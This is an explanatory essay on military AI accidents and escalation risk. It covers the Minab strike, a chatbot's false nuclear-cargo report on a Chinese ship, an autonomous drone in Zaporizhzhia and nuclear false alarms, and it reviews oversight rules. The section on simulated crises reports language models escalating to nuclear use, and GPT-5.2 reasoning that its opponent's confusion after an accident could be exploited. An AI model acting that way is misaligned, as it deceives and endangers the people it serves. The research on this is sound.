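The case for blaming people is that they supplied the wrong information and had several chances to correct it. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound was probably a "deliberate target". The US military chooses such targets in advance from lists built over decades and checked by its lawyers. At the time of the strike, it used AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets. Unnamed officials quoted in the New York Times in March also blamed human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

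Albergotti adds that AI might have saved the school. Computer-vision software can compare old and new satellite images in detail, but reviewers normally ask for this only after noticing something odd. Even an ordinary internet search could have found the school. He also quotes Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon project that became Maven, warning against relying too heavily on machines and cutting short human review.

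The argument for blaming AI rests mostly on speed. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff in earlier conflicts took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, whereas with Maven much of that work took several minutes. Faster software doesn't by itself reduce the time available for review, since planners could have used the hours they saved to check targets. But the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, which compressed the schedule. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the resulting urgency contributed to the error.

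If reviewers needed half an hour to check recent images and public records for each target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Twenty people could finish in 25 hours, while one person working eight hours a day would need about two months. An AI tool that drew up the list in minutes would therefore have shifted the bottleneck to the reviewers, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut.

Albergotti and Klare seem to disagree about where the target came from. Albergotti says people probably added it to a longstanding list. Klare, citing a preliminary military assessment, says it ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, though he also calls AI's role unclear. Both could be right, since people could have compiled the database from which Maven later helped produce the first-day list.

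Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that checks the intelligence behind a target for signs that the target should be disqualified. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies. This suggests an automated check was feasible, but doesn't show that Palantir had promised one earlier.

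The false record existed before Maven used it, so people working without AI might have ordered the same strike. But with a slower process, reviewers would have had more time per target, or planners might have left the site for a later day. On the available evidence, the main cause was people's failure to correct the record. AI probably contributed because it allowed a faster pace and because staff trusted it, but the officials' accounts don't include enough detail to show that the school would have survived without it.

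In September 2026, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They said the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that its failure "went beyond negligence". Under Hoffmann's convention, the strike still counts as an accident if nobody meant to hit a school, but that doesn't determine whether anyone is legally responsible.

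### What the US military has published about Minab

The Pentagon does not appear to have published its investigation by late November 2026. Hegseth had announced the inquiry in March and promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April. A US official told Cohen that the process had taken longer since then because failures going back years needed to be examined.

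The military also skipped the last of the three stages in which it normally assesses damage after a strike. Analysts completed the first two within a week, and the results indicated that the US was responsible. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency would usually study all the relevant images and other intelligence, but nobody had ordered it by early July. One official said the independent investigation had replaced this stage, while a source argued that the two could have run at the same time. Central Command also restricted access to the investigation's interviews, so officers who were still planning strikes may not have learned from them.

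In October, sources said advisers to Hegseth intended to hold back the report on the Iran school strike until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The House Armed Services Committee had proposed requiring the Pentagon to give it the final report within 30 days of completion. On 22 November, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), on the Russian news site 72news.ru, relayed an article in The Atlantic and reported that the causes of the strike remained undisclosed.

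### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the Iran war in spring 2026, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that a chatbot had helped to write. The story became public in September, when Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They relied on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command where the intelligence originated responded to them.

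An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot's answer drew on both public information and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). It wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Retellings of the CNN story differ on who combined the information. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says that the chatbot did. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst entered the combined information into the chatbot. To prevent a repeat, limiting or logging the chatbot's access might help if it searched the secret material itself, but training and review would matter more if the analyst selected the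 material.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. The report format added no evidence, but it may have made the claim look better founded, because readers of a formal report would normally assume that an analyst had already checked the claim. If they had seen it in a chatbot's answer, they might have asked how the chatbot reached it.

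The military acted quickly on the report, and aircraft were already in the air as armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the mistake. The Indian Express credits the discovery to more experienced analysts who went back to the underlying information.

No public account explains what prompted them to check. If every such operation requires a final look at the raw intelligence, the system of checks worked, though very late. But if somebody happened to have doubts, the next false report might get through. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, what checks, if any, the report had passed before it circulated is also unknown.

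One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That is possible but hard to assess. US intelligence agencies made a similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when the US accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, and the result was a diplomatic quarrel. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, especially if either side had opened fire.

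AI's role in the error is clearer here than at Minab, because the chatbot seems to have produced the false claim. The analyst was responsible for passing it on, and the organisation for letting it circulate. The episode was strictly a near miss rather than an AI accident, because nobody boarded the ship and no harm is known to have followed.

The mistake may not have been unusual, since a source told CNN that chatbots had produced false claims elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, some officials said AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to work faster, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny. Neither the ship's actual cargo nor the chatbot's identity is public, so outsiders can't test whether a different model would have made the same mistake.

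### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Digital Trends, human operators had programmed the drone to fly towards a filling station, and an AI system on board then selected the exact object to attack, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone didn't reach them and exploded nearby.

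An expert quoted by the New York Times called one attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with self-targeting AI had killed civilians. With earlier AI drones, a person usually helped choose the target, and software handled only the final approach. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in the wreckage from the attack, a small computer that can run image-recognition models without a radio link. Ukrainian officials said the code on board showed which kinds of object the system had been trained to recognise and attack.

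If that account is correct, the drone was an autonomous weapon, even though people had chosen the area where it would look for a target. The operators could predict roughly where it would explode but not exactly what it would aim at, and apparently nobody approved its final choice of target.

It is doubtful whether this was an accident. People who send an explosive drone to a city filling station can expect it to kill civilians, and may intend it to. The Russian operators' orders aren't public. The deaths would count as an AI accident only if the AI's behaviour had contributed to them and the operators had either wanted to avoid them or intended a different kind of target.

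It's also unclear whether the AI malfunctioned. It may have chosen the kind of object its developers intended, and the drone may then have missed for another reason, such as damage from air defences or a mechanical fault. A human-controlled drone could have killed the same people in the same way. An error in the recognition software would be a stronger reason to blame AI, and it would be a concern far beyond Zaporizhzhia because every drone with the same model could repeat it.

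Much of the technical evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in publicising Russian attacks. Investigators had the wreckage to work from, but outsiders would need to examine the code to be sure of their findings. Ukraine has itself tested fully autonomous systems against fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its former defence minister said those tests had killed no civilians.

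### What the cases share

Software produced or passed on a false identification in both Patriot shootdowns, at Minab, and in the case of the Chinese ship. The Zaporizhzhia drone may have identified its target correctly.

| Case | Role of the software | Who could have stopped it | Harm | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, 2003 | Classified an aircraft as a missile | The battery's crew, within about a minute | Two dead | None in the modern sense; conventional automation contributed heavily |
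| American F/A-18, 2003 | Displayed a false missile and launched automatically | The crew and headquarters, by keeping the launchers inactive or leaving automatic mode | One dead | As for the Tornado |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Recommended a target from outdated data | Analysts, reviewers and commanders, before launch | More than 150 dead by most counts | Probably contributed; extent disputed |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Misidentified the cargo and helped write the report | The analyst, then anyone who checked the source | None known | High, if the unnamed sources are right |
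| Zaporizhzhia drone, 2026 | Reportedly selected the object to attack | The operators, before the final selection | Three dead | Unclear |

Better information existed in most of these cases, but it didn't reach the people who needed it in time. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to its headquarters. The analyst's note on the Minab school was in a separate system. Officials found the evidence against the report on the Chinese ship in the raw intelligence, but only after aircraft had taken off. Another person approving the output would have helped only if that person had looked at something other than the output. Grid operators have the same problem when a safety check uses the same wrong line status as the controller it checks.

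Time pressure had different sources. A Patriot crew had perhaps a minute to decide, because a real missile would have arrived by then. At Minab, the US had chosen when to attack and how many targets to hit on the first day. No public account of the Chinese ship explains why anyone had to send the report before checking it. In the last two cases, people could have slowed down at less risk than the Patriot crew, though a delay would still have had military disadvantages.

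### What the public record leaves out

The Patriot shootdowns are the best documented of these cases because official bodies in two countries investigated them and published at least part of their findings. Outsiders know about the 2026 cases mainly from journalists, unnamed officials and, in the Zaporizhzhia case, one side in the war. Outsiders have no logs showing what Maven displayed about the school, which parts of the ship's manifest the chatbot received, or what the drone's camera recorded before the explosion. Those records would show whether the AI failed or followed instructions that people should not have given.

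Accident rates are missing too. The US says it struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war. An error rate of one in a thousand would have meant at least 13 mistaken strikes, but no public review has checked the whole list. Minab became known partly because so many children died there, and a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse might never have made the news.

Successes are just as hard to count. An AI system may have warned an analyst not to target a hospital, but armies have little reason to publish such near misses. Nobody outside the armed forces can tell whether AI has raised or lowered the rate of mistaken strikes per target without those cases or comparable figures for targets that people chose without AI. Even if AI has made each strike more accurate, an army that uses it to attack many more targets could still kill more civilians by mistake.

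## Why can a military error grow into a wider disaster?

A military error can grow into a wider disaster because an opponent may retaliate. If a missile hits the wrong ship, the damage may end there, or the ship's government may mistake the accident for the start of an attack and fire back. The conflict can then escalate as each side responds to what it believes the other has done. A blackout, by contrast, spreads through physical effects such as overloaded lines, whatever people believe caused it.

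War also makes the first error more likely, because an enemy is trying to cause one, and gives people less chance to catch it in time.

### An enemy, little data and much secrecy

Unlike a storm that damages a power grid, an enemy changes its behaviour to get past defences. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare among the ways to distort what an AI system observes. The better the system works at first, the more reason the enemy has to make its inputs unfamiliar. Suppose an army's software recognises 95% of enemy tanks in tests. Once the enemy learns this, it will cover its tanks with new netting and park decoys beside them, and the test result may no longer hold on the battlefield.

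Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data before anyone uses them. A system that kept learning in the field might adjust to the new netting. But Areej points out that an enemy could then manipulate what it learned, and that its earlier certification would mean less as its behaviour changed.

Military AI also has few examples of real combat to learn from. An army may go decades without fighting the enemy its software is meant to recognise. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, describes the extreme case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Designers of software to detect a nuclear attack would have to train it on simulated data, because there is no large collection of real attacks. Grid operators also lack examples of rare emergencies, but they have years of measurements from the network they run.

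Secrecy makes military errors harder to correct. After the 2003 blackout, investigators published the sequence of failures, so any utility could check its own alarms and relays. Armed forces often withhold such findings, as the Pentagon has done with its Minab inquiry, so a flaw one unit has found may remain in another unit's software.

### The pressure to act first

An armed force that waits for a system to pass every test may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Horowitz and Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who wrote about the Patriot shootdowns, examine this problem in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. They argue that armed forces want reliable weapons but may still put technological advantage ahead of safety, partly because accidents are routine in military life, even in training. If each side expects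 the other to skimp on testing, both may do so and end up with less reliable systems. Horowitz and Scharre expect the pressure to skimp to be strongest just before and during a war, when a delay might lead to deaths.

Horowitz uses "strategic stability" to mean a balance in which neither side feels a need to start or escalate a war unless it has deliberately chosen to. Among nuclear powers, this depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. In a crisis, a government that is sure of its second strike can wait when it receives an alarm, but if it expects to lose its weapons in the first minutes, it has a reason to use them early.

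AI could weaken that assurance without anyone firing a shot. Drones and image-recognition software might track the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and networks of underwater sensors might follow missile submarines through narrow seas. Even if the tracking works poorly, leaders who believe it works may feel pressure to strike first.

Fast conventional warfare could also make false alarms more dangerous. Horowitz suggests that leaders who fear losing a conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision might adopt "launch on warning" (firing before the incoming missiles land) or authorize local commanders in advance to launch. Either policy leaves less time to find out that an alarm is false. Time pressure also makes people more likely to rely on intuition, and they may then find an AI system's confident answer especially hard to resist.

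### When two automated forces meet

*Autonomous weapons operational risk*, Scharre's 2016 report for CNAS, divides the risk of autonomous weapons into the probability that people lose control of them and the consequences if they do. It compares these weapons with ones that need a person's approval for each target. If both kinds had the same flaw in their recognition software, a person approving targets might notice the problem after the first bad strike, but an autonomous weapon could repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition.

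The danger grows when the other side has autonomous weapons too. Suppose two countries claim the same strait and patrol it with armed, uncrewed boats. The northern navy has programmed its boats to block any intruder, and the southern navy's boats are set to fire on any vessel that approaches at high speed. A navigation error takes a southern boat into the northern patrol area. A northern boat speeds towards it to block its path, and the southern boat fires. Other boats on both sides detect the shot and follow their own rules for a battle. Within a minute, several boats have sunk, and each navy has a log showing that the other made the first hostile move.

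After the navigation error, both programs worked as their designers intended. Each might also have passed every test, because neither navy could test its boats against the other's secret rules. Automatic rules combined just as badly when the Virginia data centres dropped off the grid in 2024, but the companies and the grid operator could compare records afterwards, which rival navies in a crisis are unlikely to do.

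A human crew might handle an unexpected encounter at sea differently from software. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of an order to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." An experienced captain can apply that order to a situation nobody foresaw, by radioing a warning or turning away. With software, commanders have to choose the response in advance, and they can't anticipate every encounter.

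Next, both governments have to decide what the shooting meant. The southern government may say truthfully that nobody ordered it, but the northern government cannot easily check this and knows an attacker could say the same. This problem is older than AI, since a nervous gunner can also fire without orders. Autonomous weapons add another doubt, because the boat may have followed its program and still done something no commander wanted.

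Even governments that want to stop fighting may have trouble doing so. One reason to make a weapon autonomous is to let it continue when jamming cuts its radio link, but without the link it can't receive an order to return. In June 2026, a Ukrainian drone developer claimed that ten AI-controlled drones had lost communications and then identified and attacked Russian soldiers, according to Homeland Security Newswire. If a ceasefire had begun in the meantime, nobody could have called them back. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty because the news had not reached them.

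Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that spirals out of control at machine speed, by analogy with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down and back up within about half an hour. Stock exchanges responded with automatic "circuit breakers", which, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law explains, temporarily halt trading in a stock when its price swings too far. An exchange can stop every trader at once because they all trade through it, but two enemies have no shared authority that can pause both sides' weapons. A commander who pauses only their own weapons may lose them.

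Software can make a war faster only where decisions take up much of the time. They may take up most of it in cyber operations or close-range fighting. A long-range nuclear missile takes about half an hour to arrive however quickly a computer launches it, so the greater worry with nuclear weapons is that people will believe a false warning.

### Three nuclear false alarms

Early-warning systems produced several false warnings during the Cold War. None involved AI, but they show what can go wrong and what kinds of checks can stop it.

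On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, displayed a massive Soviet missile attack. The cause was a simulated attack, meant for testing and training, that had got into the live warning system. Soviet land-based missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive and missiles from nearby submarines much less, so a president would have had only minutes to decide on a response. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no launches, and ended the alert in less than ten minutes.

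On 3 June 1980, screens at US command posts again showed incoming missiles. This time the number of missiles kept changing and differed between command posts. NORAD's equipment constantly sent test messages with a missile count of zero, and a faulty computer chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but the officers on duty again found nothing on the sensors. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

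The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check. A satellite warning system called Oko signalled a US missile launch, apparently because its sensors registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glow of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had only minutes, and ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Scharre, writes that the system showed five missiles and that Petrov reasoned a real American attack would have involved far more. Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

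Rodriguez writes that reporting an attack would almost certainly have led to retaliation, and Horowitz thinks that nuclear war "could have easily resulted". Horowitz's judgement seems safer, because Petrov didn't command any missiles, his superiors would still have had to decide, and ground radar would eventually have found nothing. But it was a tense time, only weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, and nobody can be sure that his superiors would have waited.

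In 1979 and 1980, officers could check a false display against sensors that didn't depend on it. In 1983, Petrov compared the warning with his own idea of how a war would start. AI could weaken both kinds of check. If software combined satellite and radar data, officers might have no independent source to check its assessment against. A watch officer might also trust an AI system more than Petrov trusted Oko. Horowitz warns that a government with complete confidence in its software might remove the watch officer altogether.

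### When two checks depend on one source

A second check is useful only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a military headquarters receives ten false reports of an attack each year, and two analysts check each report. Each analyst catches 90% of the false reports. If they work independently, the first analyst misses one report a year, and the second misses one in ten of those:

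10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year, or one false report in ten years.

Now suppose that the second analyst relies on the same AI output as the first. Any error in that output which convinced the first analyst convinces the second as well, so the second check catches none of the reports that got past the first:

10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1 a year.

The headquarters still has two analysts and two signatures on each report, but ten times as many errors get through. In practice, the checks may overlap only partly, and AI may also change the number of false reports:

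| Invented case | False reports a year | Share the first check misses | Share of those the second check misses | False reports that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 10 | 10% | 10% | One in ten years |
| Partly shared source | 10 | 10% | 50% | One in two years |
| Same AI output | 10 | 10% | 100% | One a year |
| Same AI output, but the AI produces fewer false reports | 1 | 10% | 100% | One in ten years |

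The last row gives the best argument for accepting a shared source. If AI reduces false reports by 90%, it makes up for the loss of the second check. But AI also makes reports quicker to write, and if the number of reports grew tenfold, the gain would disappear. A headquarters would find it much harder to count the false reports that both analysts accepted than to measure how often they disagree.

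A false report that gets through doesn't necessarily start a war, because someone still has to act on it and the other side has to respond. For example, the false report about the Chinese ship got through, but officials stopped the boarding.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in the position of national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which copies of the same model controlled eight imaginary countries that interacted for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, the copies chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, one of them peaceful, and ran each combination ten times.

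The researchers scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, with ordinary diplomacy at 0 and violence at 28. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the whole simulation. In the peaceful situation, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern they could use to predict these jumps.

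GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 did so in 0.21% of its actions in the peaceful situation. The eight countries together took nearly 600 actions in each two-week simulation, so this rate amounted to an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7% of its actions.

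These models are now several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. The countries had simple histories, some had conflicting goals from the start, and different prompts might have produced different behaviour.

In a more elaborate experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

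At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 14% is two cases and 7% is one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice by accident, while Gemini chose it deliberately.

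Payne designed the game so that the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action. Only that model knew the action was an accident, so its opponent couldn't tell it from an attack. About 86% of the games included at least one accident, and some models tried to benefit from the confusion. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and that this could be useful.

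How much harm an accident does depends heavily on how far the two sides have already escalated on purpose. In the two games that ended in all-out war by accident, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation then raised both to the maximum. A similar accident during a diplomatic protest would have done much less harm.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, including threats, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so testing its restraint without time pressure would have been badly misleading.

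There are reasons to discount some of this aggression. Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them tolerant of risk, so the models were partly acting out assigned roles. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other details in those scenarios. The games had winners and losers but no human players to compare with the models, and the models' bad choices caused no real deaths.

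In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested more models on a simpler task. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, written by experts in international relations. They changed the country that each model advised and added sentences about the danger, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

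In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Almost all of these were threats. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. These results probably differ from Payne's largely because of the format, since each answer here stood alone, while Payne's models had to respond to an opponent turn after turn.

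The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two advisers asking the same question a minute apart might therefore get different recommendations on whether to threaten nuclear force. The answers also varied by country, with the models choosing nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

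The study's multiple-choice format left out much of what a government would do in a crisis, such as consulting allies, negotiating conditionally or asking for more information. In a small repeat sample that included "none of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. The study also had no answers from human experts to the same questions. It cites an earlier US–China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, and another study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

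These experiments show that a language model's restraint can depend on wording, deadlines and chance. They do not show what would happen if a government used one in a real crisis, and no government is known to plan to let a language model decide on a nuclear launch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A government would therefore find it hard to reassure a rival about such a system, even if it wanted to.

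### Why most military accidents might stay contained

Horowitz also presents the opposing case, and much of it is persuasive. Armed forces want weapons that work, which gives them reason to avoid systems with large safety flaws. Leaders want to keep control over how a conflict develops, so they have little reason to hand a nuclear decision to software. The US military has already been slower to adopt AI because its reliability is hard to prove.

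People make deadly mistakes too, especially when they are tired, angry or badly trained. Software that recognised an airliner correctly could prevent the sort of accident that starts a crisis. Better intelligence might also help governments judge each other's strength, and Horowitz and Scharre think this could prevent some conflicts.

AI could also give leaders more time. In a hypothetical attack, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, analysts need ten minutes to identify the launch, and leaders need five to send an order, which leaves 15 minutes for the decision. If software identified the launch in one minute, leaders would have 24. The extra time would help if leaders used it to check the warning. The first day of the Iran war is a discouraging precedent, because US forces used faster target selection to strike more targets.

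The fear that AI will expose every nuclear weapon may be exaggerated too. To destroy a country's mobile missiles, an attacker would have to track all of them at once, send their positions to its own weapons, and hit them before they moved. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and can't communicate easily. Horowitz thinks an attacker would probably hesitate when so much could go wrong.

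Armed forces have accidents all the time, and very few have led to wars. In July 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran did not openly attack US forces in response, and its war with Iraq ended the following month. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear power. The missile killed nobody, and Pakistan protested and demanded an investigation but did not fire back. In both cases, leaders had time to consider what had happened and had reasons not to fight.

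That record is less reassuring about rare nuclear crises. If each of the three false alarms had carried a 20% chance of war, the world would still have had about an even chance of avoiding war. The record also comes from a period when people made nearly all the decisions between an accident and the response. Leaders can intervene only if they have time, and the two navies in the strait might lose their boats before either government knew there was a problem.

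Some leaders have been willing to automate part of the nuclear launch process. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter which, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. It was apparently meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

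Horowitz thinks the worried and the reassuring accounts could both be right at different times. People may trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after failures have made them cautious. He expects the danger to depend above all on how confident a country is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. By that reasoning, the riskiest early-warning AI would belong to a government that lacks this confidence, because it would have the strongest reason to respond quickly and the least patience for testing.

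## What limits accidents in each setting?

Grid operators and armed forces have four main defences against AI accidents: engineering limits on what the software can do, tests before use, human approval of its actions, and laws backed by investigations. Grids have stronger engineering limits, and their investigations are more open. The US military has detailed rules for reviewing autonomous weapons, but the rules leave out much of the software that helps people choose targets.

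### Engineering limits

A grid's last line of defence usually contains no AI. Relays disconnect a faulty line whichever program was managing the power flow, and automatic load shedding starts at a fixed frequency. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), advised owners of critical infrastructure on keeping such protections as they add AI. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out four principles:

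1. Understand AI, including how it fails and what staff need to know to question it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task at all, or whether an established technology would do.
3. Establish governance, so that named people are responsible for the system and somebody tests it continually.
4. Embed oversight and failsafes, so that the plant can keep running safely when the AI fails.

The agencies want owners to set thresholds at which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI. For example, a program that manages voltage could hand over to fixed settings whenever the voltage leaves a set range. This works only if somebody maintains the old controls and staff can still use them, so the agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and what they can see and hear.

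A fallback can also cause problems if a thousand sites have the same threshold, because they may all hand over at once, much as the Virginia data centres all switched to backup power. Grid companies would need to test the handover across many sites together as well as at each one.

Another recommendation is to send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way back in. A model that can only read data can't open a circuit breaker, though it may still mislead staff. This separation is harder to keep for the most urgent tasks, which the Idaho taxonomy assigns to devices in the field. CISA and its partners give their firmest warning about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

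Weapons have fewer independent safeguards. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets the main American rules. Designers must give commanders confidence that a weapon will finish its attack within the intended time and area. A weapon that can't do this must stop or get further instructions from its operator. Its controls must show clearly what it is doing and how to switch it off.

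Range, fuel and ammunition also limit the damage from one faulty weapon. But a geographic boundary set in software works only if the weapon's navigation is accurate, and an enemy may jam it. An explosion is irreversible, but a grid operator can often reconnect a power line that tripped by mistake.

The directive leaves a large gap by excluding cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and systems that aren't weapons. It doesn't cover the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, and it probably doesn't cover Maven, although Maven can recommend both a target and the weapon to use. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike, as a weapon system. Targeting software would then undergo the same kind of review as the missile it directs.

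### Testing before use

CISA and its partners recommend testing AI in stages. Engineers start with a simple test system, move to a realistic copy connected to actual control hardware, and only then try the AI on live equipment. This can expose delays and incompatible equipment before they affect customers, but it can't show that a model will work properly in a storm unlike any in the tests.

There is also no agreed minimum for how well an AI system must perform. The agencies say that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, so each company largely decides what counts as good enough. In their fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. It also wants false alarms to be "rare" but doesn't give a number.

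Even a low false alarm rate matters because real failures are also rare. Suppose a company checks 1,000 generators a month and two are about to fail. A model that catches both, but also flags 1% of the healthy machines, produces about ten false alarms and two real ones. Five out of six alarms are false, even though the model judged 99% of the machines correctly. Engineers who keep finding false alarms may stop investigating, so the agencies advise owners to compare false alarms with how often the real event occurs.

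Directive 3000.09 is more demanding on paper. It requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the head of research for the first decision and the head of acquisition for the second. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. This is a sensible response to out-of-distribution inputs, but it only works if someone notices the change.

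The directive exempts supervised systems from the senior review if they defend a manned base or ship against sudden or massed attacks and target objects rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt, despite the shootdowns of 2003, though it would still need ordinary testing. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

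Outsiders can't tell how often officials use the exemptions or refuse approval. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions about how the Pentagon was applying the process. The Pentagon was still saying little about specific weapons when DefenseScoop returned to the subject in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

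The Pentagon now has fewer people checking weapons tests. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people buying them. Its staff was to fall from 94 to 46, and it lost its contractor support. Hegseth said the office was doing redundant work, and the Pentagon expected to save over $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, so the cuts don't prove that any weapon is less safe. But under the directive, this office is responsible for setting standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and judging whether the weapons it oversees have met them.

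The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 added pressure to deploy AI quickly. It promised an "AI-first" force and called for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. In a speech that month, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people want.

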